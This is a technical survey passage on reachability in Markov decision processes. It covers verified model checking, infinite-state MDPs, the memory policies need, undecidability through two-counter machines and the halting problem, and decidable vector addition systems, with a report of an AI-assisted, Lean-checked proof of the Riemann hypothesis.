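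Programming errors are a separate risk. In mcsta, the other tool in the comparison, interval iteration gave 12 wrong results, and Hartmanns and colleagues suspect bugs in the code that collapses end components. To address such errors, Kohlen and colleagues wrote a version of interval iteration and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their code rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding can widen the interval but cannot exclude the true value. On 49 benchmark problems, most with millions of states, it was as fast as the unverified code. The proof does not yet cover the code that collapses end components, where the mcsta bugs are suspected.

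*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how to check a model checker's answers without verifying the model checker itself. The model checker outputs its bounds with a few extra numbers per state, and a small verified program confirms them. The inequality test is enough for an upper bound, but the reverse test can accept a false lower bound. In the example with the ramp and waiting, it would accept the false bound 1 because waiting preserves it. The model checker therefore also has to give, for each state with a positive lower bound, a finite distance to the goal along actions that support the bound. No such distance exists for the bound 1, because waiting never leads to the platform. For the bound 0.9, the ramp gives a distance of one step.

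## What changes when there are infinitely many states?

A finite program has infinitely many states if even one of its counters has no upper limit. The counter might hold the length of a queue, the money in an account or the number of steps taken. A stack with no depth limit has infinitely many possible contents, and a robot in an endless corridor has infinitely many positions. In all these examples the states are countable. Real-valued quantities such as speed give uncountably many states, and some of the theorems below do not hold in that case.

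### Finite descriptions

An algorithm needs a finite input, so it can answer questions about an infinite MDP only if that MDP has a finite description. Ajdarów, Main and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time*, study one of the simplest kinds, the one-counter MDP. It consists of a finite MDP and a counter that holds a whole number from 0 upwards. Each transition adds 1 to the counter, subtracts 1 or leaves it unchanged. Each state of the resulting infinite MDP combines a state of the finite MDP, called the control state, with a counter value, as in "on the stairs, with 7 units of charge".

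The probabilities need a finite description too. Abdulla and colleagues allow several counters and give each transition a whole-number weight. The probability of a random transition is its weight divided by the total weight of the transitions available at that moment. A transition that would push a counter below 0 is unavailable, so the same control state can behave differently when a counter is empty.

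The description must also specify the goal set. This set may contain every state with a given control state, whatever the counter value, or only those where the counter is also 0. Ajdarów and colleagues treat the two cases as separate problems.

### The same graph with different answers

In a finite MDP, the graph of possible transitions settles whether a policy can reach the goal with probability 1. This is no longer true with infinitely many states, even if the agent has no choices to make. Consider a random walk on 0, 1, 2, … that steps up with probability $p$ and down with probability $q=1-p$, and stops at 0. Let $h_n$ be the probability that it ever reaches 0 from $n$. The value equation is

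$$h_0=1,\qquad h_n=p\,h_{n+1}+q\,h_{n-1}\quad\text{for } n\ge1.$$

To get from 2 to 0, the walk has to pass through 1. Getting from 2 to 1 is the same problem as getting from 1 to 0, moved up by one, so $h_2=h_1^2$. In the same way $h_n=h_1^n$. The equation for $n=1$ then becomes

$$h_1=p\,h_1^2+q,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (h_1-1)(p\,h_1-q)=0,$$

so $h_1$ is either 1 or $q/p$. If $p\le\tfrac12$, then $q/p$ is at least 1, and since $h_1$ is a probability it must be 1. If $p>\tfrac12$, the numbers $(q/p)^n$ also solve the value equation. Cameron (2022), in *Markov Chains*, proves that the probabilities of reaching a set are the least non-negative solution for countably many states as well. So $h_1$ is at most $q/p$, which is below 1, and this rules out $h_1=1$. The result is

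$$h_n=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt] (q/p)^n & \text{if } p>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

At $p=0.6$ the walk reaches 0 from $n$ with probability $(2/3)^n$, which for $n=3$ is $8/27$, or about 0.30. At $p=0.5$ it reaches 0 with probability 1, although the possible transitions are the same. Even a small change in $p$ can greatly change the probability, which from 100 is 1 at $p=0.5$ but about 0.018 at $p=0.51$. Certain arrival at $p=0.5$ still has limited practical use, because the average number of steps to reach 0 is infinite, as the lecture notes *Section 8 Hitting times* show.

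The finite-state method deletes states from which the goal is unreachable. When $p=0.6$ there are none, so the method would wrongly imply that the walk reaches 0 almost surely. This inference is correct in a finite MDP because the chance of success from the remaining states has a positive lower bound, and the agent can keep trying. In the walk, the chance from $n$ is $(2/3)^n$, which has no positive lower bound, and a walk that fails to reach 0 tends to drift further away. *How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) uses this walk to show that every state can have a positive chance of reaching the goal even though only the goal itself reaches it almost surely. Some infinite systems avoid this problem because they are decisive, meaning that with probability 1 they either reach the goal or enter a state from which it is unreachable.

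Cutting the walk off at a large number $N$ does not always give a good approximation. Suppose that an upward step at $N$ leaves the walk where it is. The system is now finite and reaches 0 with probability 1 for every $N$, so for $p=0.6$ the error stays the same as $N$ grows. If reaching $N$ counts as failure instead, the probability of reaching 0 from 3 is about 0.284 for $N=10$ and approaches the true value, $8/27$, from below as $N$ grows.

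If the probabilities vary from state to state, the answer can depend on whether an infinite series converges. Let the walk step up from $i$ with probability $p_i$ and down with probability $q_i$. Cameron shows that it reaches 0 with probability 1 exactly when the sum

$$1+\frac{q_1}{p_1}+\frac{q_1q_2}{p_1p_2}+\frac{q_1q_2q_3}{p_1p_2p_3}+\dots$$

is infinite. With $q_i/p_i=i/(i+1)$, the sum is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, which is infinite, so the walk is sure to arrive with probability 1 even though an upward step is likelier at every state. With $q_i/p_i=i^2/(i+1)^2$, the sum is $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, and the probability of reaching 0 from 1 is $1-6/\pi^2$, or about 0.39. In both walks the probability of an upward step falls towards 1/2 as $i$ grows.

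Possible reachability, sure reachability and staying inside a set with certainty still depend only on the graph, but the searches that decide them in a finite MDP may run forever. For example, if a walk on the natural numbers can only step down, the search for states that surely reach 0 adds 1, then 2, then 3, and never finishes.

### When no policy is best

In a finite MDP, some policy always attains the value. This can fail when there are infinitely many states, as Abdulla and colleagues show with an example that uses a single counter. The agent can increase the counter any number of times before it gambles. More increases bring the probability of success closer to 1, but every policy that gambles risks getting stuck with the counter at 0.

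Suppose the counter is the charge in a robot's battery. The robot starts at a charging post with an empty battery, and each step there adds one unit. Once it leaves, it cannot come back. Each attempt at the stairs uses one unit and succeeds with probability 1/2. If the robot leaves with $n$ units, it reaches the platform with probability $1-2^{-n}$. Charging for longer brings this probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the value is 1 and the platform is limit-sure.

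No policy attains this value, even with randomisation. Let $w_n$ be the probability that the robot leaves with exactly $n$ units. Its probability of success is

$$\sum_{n\ge0} w_n\,(1-2^{-n}).$$

The $w_n$ add up to at most 1, and each is multiplied by a number below 1, so the total is below 1. A robot that never leaves has all $w_n$ equal to 0 and never succeeds. Reachability is therefore not almost-sure.

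The finite-state proof fails because there are now infinitely many memoryless policies, such as "leave at 1 unit" and "leave at 2 units", and each is worse than the next. Choosing actions that attain the maximum in the value equation doesn't work either. Every state at the post has value 1. Charging preserves that value, while leaving at $n$ units lowers it to $1-2^{-n}$. Charging is therefore the only action that attains the maximum, but a robot that always charges never arrives.

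Staying inside a set is easier in this respect, provided the MDP is finitely branching, meaning each state has only finitely many possible next states. The agent then always has a best policy, which is to pick at each step an action that maximises the expected value of the next state, where "value" now means the highest probability of staying inside forever. Under this policy, the probability of staying inside for $n$ steps is at least the value of the start state. Since this holds for every $n$, the probability of staying inside forever is also at least that value.

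### How much a policy has to remember

Memoryless policies are still nearly optimal for reaching a goal. Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that in any countable MDP, for every $\varepsilon>0$, a single memoryless deterministic policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value from every start state. Kiefer and colleagues explain the proof in two stages.

For any one start state, some memoryless policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value. To see this in a finitely branching MDP, consider any policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the value. Every success happens after finitely many steps, so for some $n$ the probability that this policy succeeds within $n$ steps is at most $\varepsilon$ below the value. Only finitely many states lie within $n$ steps of the start. Counting any exit from this region as failure gives a finite MDP, which has an optimal memoryless policy. That policy does at least as well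 as the original policy did within $n$ steps. The argument also covers states with infinitely many next states, because each can be replaced by a chain of states with two next states each.

Ornstein builds one policy for all start states by numbering the states and handling them in turn. In round $i$, he takes a memoryless policy that is very good from state $i$, but fixes its choices only at the states where it comes within $\varepsilon_i$ of the best value still possible. Fixing them everywhere could greatly lower the values of other states. With this restriction, each round lowers the value of any state by at most $\varepsilon_i$, and the $\varepsilon_i$ shrink so fast that the total loss stays below $\varepsilon$.

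Memoryless policies also suffice for reaching the goal with probability 1. We can restrict the MDP to states from which some policy reaches the goal almost surely, and to actions that keep the agent among them. By Ornstein's theorem, one memoryless policy succeeds with probability at least 1/2 from all of these states. By Lévy's zero-one law, the chance of success given the history so far tends to 0 on almost every trajectory that fails. Under this memoryless policy, that chance never falls below 1/2, so failure has probability 0.

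A memoryless policy can still be an infinite table with one entry per state. There are uncountably many such tables but only countably many programs, so most of the tables have no finite description. The robot at the charging post needs only a short rule, such as "leave with 10 or more units". Ajdarów and colleagues study such rules, which divide the counter values into intervals and fix an action for each interval and control state. In one-counter MDPs, these rules can approximate the value but do not always attain it.

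Staying safe can require unlimited memory if a state has infinitely many possible next states. In an example that Kiefer and colleagues analyse, the agent stands at a junction of corridors numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Corridor $i$ ends in a pit with probability $2^{-i}$ and otherwise leads back to the junction. A memoryless policy runs the same positive risk on every round, so it ends in the pit with probability 1. Any finite amount of memory has the same outcome. But if the agent takes corridor $k+1$ on the first round, $k+2$ on the second and so on, its total risk is at most

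$$2^{-(k+1)}+2^{-(k+2)}+\dots=2^{-k}.$$

The agent can make this as small as it likes by choosing a large enough $k$. It only has to know how many steps it has taken. A policy that uses only the current state and the number of steps taken is called a Markov policy.

### Visiting a set infinitely often

A patrolling robot has to return to its base infinitely often, which is a stronger requirement than reaching it once. This is called a Büchi objective, and it can require unlimited memory even when each state has only a few possible next states. Suppose the robot climbs a ladder from its base and may step off at any rung. From rung $i$ it gets back to base with probability $1-2^{-i}$ and is otherwise lost. A robot that always steps off at the same rung is eventually lost, and one that climbs forever never returns. The robot has a positive probability of returning infinitely often if it climbs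 one rung higher on each trip, but then it has to remember a rung number that grows without limit.

A Markov policy can do this too, because the robot can work out which round it is on from the number of steps taken. In 1979 Theodore Hill asked whether Markov policies always come arbitrarily close to the value for such objectives in countable MDPs. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues found that they do not (*Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs*, 2019). Their full proof, in *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable MDPs* (2026), constructs an MDP in which the value is 1 and every Markov policy succeeds with probability 0.

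In the example, the agent moves along an endless chain. At link $n$, it enters a tree of height $n$ with probability $1/n$ and otherwise moves to the next link. A tree of height 0 is a goal state. Any other tree offers two successive chances to enter a tree whose height is one less. Each chance comes up with probability 0.7, and the agent may decline it. If the agent accepts, then with probability $1/(n^2+1)$ it can never reach a goal state.

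A good policy accepts chances until it has found one goal state in the current tree, then turns down the rest. It finds a goal state in each tree it enters with probability at least $1-(3/7)^2$, or about 0.82, if we leave aside the risk of getting lost. Since $0.82\cdot(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots)$ is infinite, it visits infinitely many goal states with probability 1. In tree $n$ it accepts at most $n$ chances on average, so the probability of getting lost there, including the $1/n$ chance of entering, is at most

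$$\frac1n\cdot n\cdot\frac{1}{n^2+1}=\frac{1}{n^2+1}.$$

These numbers have a finite sum, so the agent can make the total risk arbitrarily small by turning down every chance in the first $k$ trees, for a large enough $k$.

This policy has to remember one bit: whether it has already found a goal state in the current tree. A memoryless policy treats both cases alike, so it keeps taking risks after it has found one. Given that a memoryless policy enters tree $n$, let $t_n$ be the probability that it finds a goal state there without getting lost, and $d_n$ the probability that it gets lost there. The 2026 proof shows that $d_n\ge0.008\,t_n$ for every memoryless policy. Such a policy has a positive chance of never getting lost only if $\sum d_n/n$ is finite, and a positive chance of visiting infinitely many goal states only if $\sum t_n/n$ is infinite. By the inequality, the first sum is infinite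 whenever the second is, so no memoryless policy can meet both conditions.

Counting steps does not help either. The proof adds states to some paths so that all paths from the start to a given state have the same length. The current state then determines the number of steps taken, so a Markov policy can do no better than a memoryless one.

The 2019 paper also proves that a step counter and one extra bit are always enough to come arbitrarily close to the value. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) determines the memory needed for a wider family of objectives. For each kind of countable MDP, the table gives the memory that always suffices to come within any $\varepsilon>0$ of the value from a given start state.

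| Objective | Finitely branching | Infinitely branching |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a set | none | none |
| Stay inside a set | none | step counter |
| Visit a set infinitely often | step counter and one bit | step counter and one bit |

For all three objectives, if some policy attains the value exactly, then some memoryless policy does too. Policies need memory in the ladder and the trees only because no optimal policy exists there.

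Kiefer and colleagues point out that the extra bit does not make a policy much harder to compute or learn, since one can make two copies of each state, one for each value of the bit. The main difficulty is that there are already infinitely many states.

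## Why can no algorithm decide reachability for every infinite-state system?

No algorithm can decide reachability for every infinite-state system, because some of these systems can carry out any computation. Asking whether such a system reaches a goal amounts to asking whether a computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide for every program. Two unbounded counters are enough to give a system this power. Reachability can still be solved for some infinite-state systems. For example, a short formula gives the probability that the random walk on 0, 1, 2, … reaches 0.

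### Two-counter machines

A two-counter machine is a finite program with numbered lines that works on two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$. Both can grow without limit, and neither can go below 0. A line can do one of the following:

- add 1 to a counter and go to a given line;
- test a counter, go to one line if it is 0, and otherwise subtract 1 and go to another line;
- stop.

This program doubles a number:

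1. If $x=0$, go to line 4. Otherwise subtract 1 from $x$ and go to line 2.
2. Add 1 to $y$ and go to line 3.
3. Add 1 to $y$ and go to line 1.
4. STOP.

Write $(1,2,0)$ for "at line 1, with $x=2$ and $y=0$". From there the program runs as follows:

$$(1,2,0)\to(2,1,0)\to(3,1,1)\to(1,1,2)\to(2,0,2)\to(3,0,3)\to(1,0,4)\to(4,0,4).$$

It stops after seven steps with $y=4$. Starting from $x=n$ and $y=0$, it takes $3n+1$ steps.

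If line 2 adds 1 to $x$ instead of $y$, the run becomes $(1,2,0)\to(2,1,0)\to(3,2,0)\to(1,2,1)\to\cdots$. Whenever the program returns to line 1, $x$ is 2 again and $y$ has grown by 1, so the program never stops. It also never repeats a triple, so a computer that only checked for repeated triples would not detect the loop.

### Why two counters are enough

Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that two-counter machines can compute anything a computer can. The proof starts from the Turing machine, a standard model of a computer. It has a finite program that reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape, one square at a time. At any moment only finitely many squares contain a 1.

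The first step replaces the tape with two binary numbers, one for each side of the machine's current position, with the last digit of each next to that position. Moving along the tape takes the last digit off one number and appends it to the other. Appending a 0 doubles a number, as when 101 (five) becomes 1010 (ten), and appending a 1 doubles it and adds 1. Taking off the last digit halves the number and drops the remainder. The program above does the doubling. For halving, a similar program subtracts 2 from one counter for every 1 it adds to another. The whole simulation uses three counters, one for each half of the tape and one for scratch work.

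The second step packs the three counters $a$, $b$ and $c$ into the single number $2^a3^b5^c$. All three can be recovered from this number because it has only one factorisation into primes. Adding 1 to $b$ means multiplying by 3, and subtracting 1 means dividing by 3. The counter $b$ is 0 exactly when the packed number is not divisible by 3. If $a=2$, $b=1$ and $c=0$, the packed number is 12, and adding 1 to $b$ makes it 36. The second real counter holds intermediate values during these multiplications and divisions.

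The resulting machine is very slow, since it has to count to $2^{100}$ to store the number 100 in $a$, but its speed doesn't affect whether it ever stops.

### No algorithm decides halting

A program halts if it reaches a STOP line. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

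A program is a piece of text, so one program can take the text of another as its input. Let $H$ be any proposed algorithm for deciding whether a given program halts on a given input, with "halts" and "runs forever" as its possible answers. From $H$ we can build a program $D$ that takes the text of a program $P$ and runs $H$ on $P$ with that same text as $P$'s input. $D$ then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever".

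When $D$ runs on its own text, it loops forever if $H$ answers that $D$ halts, and it stops if $H$ answers that $D$ runs forever. So $H$ either gives a wrong answer or never answers, and in both cases it fails to decide halting. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, $D$ does the opposite of $H$'s answer for each entry on the diagonal.

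Halting is also undecidable for two-counter machines. Any program and its input can be translated into such a machine, so an algorithm that decided halting for these machines would decide it for every program. Gamarnik (2018), in *Computing stationary probability distributions and large deviation rates for constrained random walks*, adds that a question that seems simpler is also undecidable, namely whether a machine that starts with both counters at 0 ever returns to exactly that configuration.

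### From halting to reachability

A two-counter machine can be turned into an MDP whose states are all triples (line, $x$, $y$). Each state has one action, which carries out the line and leads to the next triple with probability 1. The system stays where it is at a STOP line. The goal set contains every triple whose line is a STOP line. The program itself is the finite description of this MDP, so a computer can easily do the translation.

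The agent never has more than one action, so there is only one policy. Nothing is random, so there is only one trajectory from the start state. If the machine halts, that trajectory reaches the goal, so the policy reaches it surely. If the machine runs forever, the trajectory never reaches the goal, so the probability of reaching it is 0. Possible, limit-sure, almost-sure and sure reachability therefore each hold exactly when the machine halts, as does reachability with probability at least $p$ for any positive $p$. An algorithm that decided any of these questions for all infinite-state MDPs would decide halting, so all of them are undecidable.

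For the same reason, no algorithm can estimate the value to within 0.4 in every case. The value in these MDPs is either 0 or 1, so such an estimate would be enough to decide whether the machine halts.

Whether a policy can keep the system inside a safe set is also undecidable. Let the safe set contain every triple whose line is *not* a STOP line. The one trajectory stays in this set exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm for this problem would decide halting. Reach-avoid is undecidable because it includes plain reaching as the case with no unsafe states.

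The difficulty in this proof comes from the unbounded counters, not from chance or choice. If neither counter could exceed $N$ and the program had $L$ lines, there would be at most $L(N+1)^2$ triples. A machine that ran for more steps than that without stopping would have repeated a triple, and since each triple determines the next, it would loop forever. For the doubling program with a limit of 9, 400 steps would be enough to determine whether it stops.

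Reachability is also undecidable for any class of systems that can simulate two-counter machines, even indirectly. The counter MDPs of Abdulla and colleagues cannot test a counter for zero, so their proof uses random checks instead. A continuous system does not need counters because, as Grover and colleagues point out, a single real number can store a Turing machine's whole tape in its binary digits. Some neural networks can also simulate counters.

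In some systems, an algorithm can estimate a probability as accurately as one likes but cannot compare it with an exact threshold. Gamarnik proves this for random walks that model queues. His walk simulates a counter machine, and a coin toss at each step decides whether the simulation continues. In the long run, the walk spends a slightly larger share of its time at its starting point if the machine ever returns to its starting configuration than if it never does. With a fair coin and a return after 99 steps, the difference is about one part in $2^{100}$. No algorithm can always tell whether the share is at most a given fraction. But given a function that proves the walk keeps drifting back towards small numbers, an algorithm can compute the share to within any positive error.

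### What a search can confirm

Like possible reachability, whether the value exceeds $p$ is semi-decidable if each state has finitely many actions, each action has finitely many possible outcomes, and a program can compute their probabilities. A computer can then calculate $V_k$, the highest probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps, for increasing $k$. If the value exceeds $p$, some $V_k$ does too.

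The random walk that starts from 3 and steps up with probability 0.6 reaches 0 within 3 steps with probability 0.064, within 5 steps with probability about 0.110, and within 13 steps with probability about 0.202. Searching 13 steps ahead is therefore enough to confirm that the value exceeds 0.2. The true value is $8/27$, or about 0.296, so a search for proof that it exceeds 0.3 would never end. For uncountably many states, Grover and colleagues need further assumptions, including a known limit on how fast the value can change between neighbouring states.

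A search can also confirm sure reachability under the same conditions. If a policy reaches the goal on every trajectory, it always does so within some fixed number $N$ of steps. Otherwise, there would be arbitrarily long trajectories that had not yet reached the goal. The first step has only finitely many outcomes, so at least one of them begins arbitrarily long trajectories of this kind. The same is true of the second step after that outcome, and so on. Following these outcomes gives an endless trajectory that never reaches the goal, which contradicts the assumption that every trajectory does. A computer can therefore try $N=1,2,3,\dots$ until it finds a policy that always reaches the goal within $N$ steps.

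A system is safe if it never reaches a bad state. A search will find a bad state if the system can reach one, but no algorithm can confirm safety for every safe system. If one could, a computer could alternate between steps of that algorithm and steps of the search. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

No algorithm can calculate, for every Turing machine, a number of steps after which it is safe to stop searching. Let $BB(n)$ be the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with $n$ states takes when it starts on a blank tape, where "states" correspond to program lines. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) lists the first four values as 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870. If an algorithm could calculate $BB(n)$, or any number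 at least as large, it could decide halting by running each machine for that many steps. So $BB$ grows faster than any function that an algorithm can compute.

### Harder than halting

*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) studies probabilistic programs, which are ordinary programs that can also toss coins. Such a program terminates almost surely if it stops with probability 1. This is almost-sure reachability with no agent making choices. The paper proves that deciding whether a probabilistic program terminates almost surely is harder than deciding whether an ordinary program halts.

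The arithmetical hierarchy compares questions by how many alternating quantifiers they need in front of a condition that a computer can check. "The program halts" means that *there is* a number $k$ such that the program has stopped after $k$ steps. "The program never halts" means that *for every* $k$ it is still running after $k$ steps. Almost-sure termination means that *for every* $\varepsilon>0$ *there is* a $k$ such that the program stops within $k$ steps with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$. Halting is therefore on the first level of the hierarchy, and almost-sure termination is on the second.

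Kaminski and Katoen show that almost-sure termination is complete for questions of the form "for every … there is …". This means that it has this form and that any other question of this form can be reduced to it. So no equivalent definition of almost-sure termination can use only one quantifier.

One such question is whether an ordinary program halts on *every* input. We can turn this into a question about almost-sure termination by building a second program that tosses a coin until it comes up heads, counts the tails, and runs the first program on that number. Every whole number has a positive chance of being the input, so the second program terminates almost surely exactly when the first halts on all inputs.

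Even a device that correctly answered every halting question could not decide almost-sure termination. For any particular $\varepsilon$, it could determine whether a search for a suitable $k$ would succeed. A single no would refute almost-sure termination, but confirming it would require a yes for $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$, and so on without end.

The table gives the forms of several questions, again assuming finitely many actions and outcomes and computable probabilities. The last column gives the answer an algorithm can always confirm when it is correct.

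| Question | Form | Confirmable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the value exceed $p$? | there is a $k$ | yes |
| Can a policy surely reach the goal? | there is a $k$ | yes |
| Can a policy surely stay in the safe set? | for every $k$ | no |
| Is the goal limit-sure? | for every $\varepsilon$ there is a $k$ | neither |
| Does a probabilistic program terminate almost surely? | for every $\varepsilon$ there is a $k$ | neither |
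| Is its average running time finite? | there is a bound such that for every $k$ | neither |

Kaminski and Katoen place the last question on the second level too, or on the third if the average must be finite for every input.

Lower bounds on a probabilistic program's expected outcome are semi-decidable, while upper bounds are harder and belong to the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The same holds for the probability of termination, which is the expected outcome when the outcome is 1 if the program stops and 0 otherwise. A computer can therefore produce lower bounds that rise towards the true probability, but no algorithm produces upper bounds that fall towards it for every program. Interval iteration, which closes in on the value from both sides in a finite MDP, thus has no general counterpart for infinite-state systems. This matters for safety because showing that a system is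 unlikely to reach a bad state requires an upper bound.

### General methods and single instances

The undecidability theorem rules out a single algorithm for the whole class, but it does not rule out an answer to any particular question. For each proposed algorithm, the diagonal argument constructs a program $D$ on which that algorithm fails, though another algorithm may handle $D$ correctly. For a single machine, either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct algorithm, and the hard part is finding out which.

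Mathematicians have sometimes done this for a large but finite collection of machines. To establish the fifth value of $BB$, they had to account for all 16,679,880,978,201 Turing machines with five states, although symmetries reduce the effective number. The post *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* explains that the halting machines were easy, because a laptop can run 47 million steps, and that it was hard to prove that each of the others runs forever.

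Such a proof does not always exist. Suppose every machine that runs forever could be proved to do so from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. Then a computer could decide halting by running the machine while listing all proofs from these axioms, until the machine stopped or a proof turned up that it never would. Since halting is undecidable, some machine must run forever without a proof from ZFC, assuming ZFC proves nothing false. Yedidia and Aaronson constructed an explicit example with 7,910 states, assuming that a somewhat stronger set of axioms is consistent. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) mentions a later machine with 748 states, which searches for a contradiction in ZFC. Stronger axioms can still prove that such a machine never halts.

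Yedidia and Aaronson also built a machine with 5,372 states that halts exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is false. In the simple version that Aaronson (2026) gives in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis says that the number of primes up to $n$ differs from a certain estimate by not much more than $\sqrt n$. A machine can test it because it is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers, namely that for every $n\ge1$

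$$\Bigl(\sum_{k\le\delta(n)}\frac1k-\frac{n^2}{2}\Bigr)^2<36\,n^3,$$

where $\delta(n)$ is a product of primes that a program can calculate from $n$. The machine checks $n=1,2,3,\dots$ and halts if the inequality ever fails. Nayebi (2023), in *On the Riemann Hypothesis and Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, reviews several proofs that the hypothesis can take this "for every" form.

Translating the machine into a two-counter machine and then into an MDP gives a system whose goal is unreachable exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Running it could refute the hypothesis but never confirm it. Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Scott Aaronson later reduced the machine to 744 states, as Aaronson reports in *Three announcements*.

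On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof are correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and an independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. It follows that neither the 5,372-state machine nor the 744-state machine ever halts.

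The proof settled this instance without a general method for deciding whether machines halt. Alpöge describes its argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis in a different setting. The argument extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but it is about number theory and gives no method for analysing an arbitrary machine. An AI system that runs on a computer is an algorithm, so the diagonal argument also applies to it.

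Using Lean did not require deciding halting either. Checking a finished proof is decidable because the proof is a finite text that the checker works through step by step, but a search for a proof through all possible texts may never end if no proof exists.

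## Which restricted infinite-state systems can be decided, for trajectories and for policies?

The undecidability proof in the previous section needs two unbounded counters that a program can test for zero. If a system has unbounded counters but no zero tests, an algorithm can decide whether some trajectory reaches a goal. No algorithm can decide for all such systems whether a policy can guarantee reaching the goal, but algorithms exist for several narrower classes.

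### Counters without zero tests

A vector addition system with states (VASS) has finitely many control states and a fixed number of counters, each holding a non-negative integer. Each transition leads from one control state to another and adds a fixed integer to each counter. A transition can be taken only if no counter would drop below 0. *Exploring VASS Parameterised by Geometric Dimension* (2026) describes these systems, also known as Petri nets, as one of the most popular models of concurrent systems.

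A VASS can check that a counter is at least 1 by subtracting 1 from it, but it has no transition that is available only when a counter is 0. Any sequence of transitions that can be taken from some counter values can therefore also be taken from larger ones.

This makes it possible to search backwards from a goal control state even though there are infinitely many counter values. Suppose a workshop can assemble a product from two parts and one screw, and can trade a part for three screws. It can reach the goal control state "assembled" in one step if it has at least two parts and one screw. It can also reach it with three parts and no screws, by trading one part first. Another round of the search finds nothing new, so these two minimal stocks describe all the stocks from which the goal is reachable. The search always ends because it can't keep finding new minimal values forever. By Dickson's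 lemma, any infinite list of counter values contains an entry that is at least as large in every counter as an earlier one.

Deciding whether a VASS can reach a control state is EXPSPACE-complete, so memory exponential in the size of the VASS's description is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. The lower bound dates from 1976 and the matching upper bound from 1978.

Reaching an exact configuration, which is a control state with specified counter values, is harder because leftovers now matter. With three parts and no screws, the workshop can assemble the product, but the trade leaves two spare screws, so it can't finish with nothing left over. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that this problem is also decidable, but in 2021 it turned out to be Ackermann-complete, so its worst-case running time outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height. Small cases are much easier. *Reachability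 in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) shows that with five counters and no control states, memory polynomial in the size of the description is enough. *PVASS Reachability is Decidable* (2025) proves that reachability stays decidable even if the system also has an unbounded stack.

### How a guarantee brings back the zero test

Suppose a controller picks the transition in some control states of a VASS and chance picks it in the others. It remains decidable whether some policy reaches a given control state with positive probability, because this depends only on whether some trajectory reaches it. But Abdulla and colleagues prove that sure, almost-sure and limit-sure reachability are all undecidable with two counters, even if every configuration has an available transition.

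They let the controller simulate a two-counter machine. The controller performs the machine's additions and subtractions directly. Where the machine tests a counter, the controller either subtracts 1, which is possible only if the counter is positive, or claims that the counter is 0. After a claim, the system randomly takes one of two transitions of equal weight. One continues the simulation as if the counter were 0. The other subtracts 1 from the counter and leads to a state with no way out.

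- If the claim is true, the subtraction is unavailable, so the simulation continues with probability 1.
- If the claim is false, both transitions are available, so the system falls into the trap with probability 1/2.

If the machine halts, a controller that makes only true claims reaches the STOP line on every trajectory. If the machine runs forever, such a controller never reaches STOP, and any other controller falls into the trap with probability 1/2 at its first false claim, so every policy succeeds with probability at most 1/2. So all three guarantees hold exactly when the machine halts, and an algorithm that decided any of them would also decide whether the machine halts.

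The endless program from the previous section keeps returning to line 1 with $x=2$ and would stop if $x$ were 0 there. If the controller falsely claims at line 1 that $x=0$, the claim goes undetected with probability 1/2 and the system reaches STOP. The goal is therefore reachable and its value is 1/2, although the program itself never stops. A single trajectory can reach the goal through false claims because each needs only one outcome in which it goes undetected, but a policy that must succeed for almost all outcomes cannot make any.

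Nor can any algorithm estimate the value to within 0.4 in every case. Suppose the transition to the trap has weight 99 and the other has weight 1. A false claim then fails with probability 0.99, while a true one still carries no risk. The value is therefore 1 if the machine halts and at most 0.01 if it does not, so an estimate to within 0.4 would reveal whether the machine halts.

For the same systems, it is also undecidable whether a controller can stay inside a safe set with probability 1. If the trap and the STOP line are both unsafe, the controller can do this only by making true claims forever, which is possible exactly when the machine never halts.

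### Who may change the counters

The construction works because a larger counter value can hurt the controller by making the transition to the trap available. This can't happen if random transitions change the control state but not the counters. Abdulla and colleagues prove that sure, almost-sure and limit-sure reachability are then decidable for any number of counters.

For almost-sure reachability, the algorithm is a version of the finite-state search that keeps only minimal counter values. From every configuration that survives the search, the controller can reach the goal within some fixed number $N$ of steps with positive probability, and a failed attempt leads to another surviving configuration. The chance of success has a positive lower bound, as in a finite MDP, because finitely many minimal configurations represent all the others. Repeated attempts therefore succeed with probability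 1.

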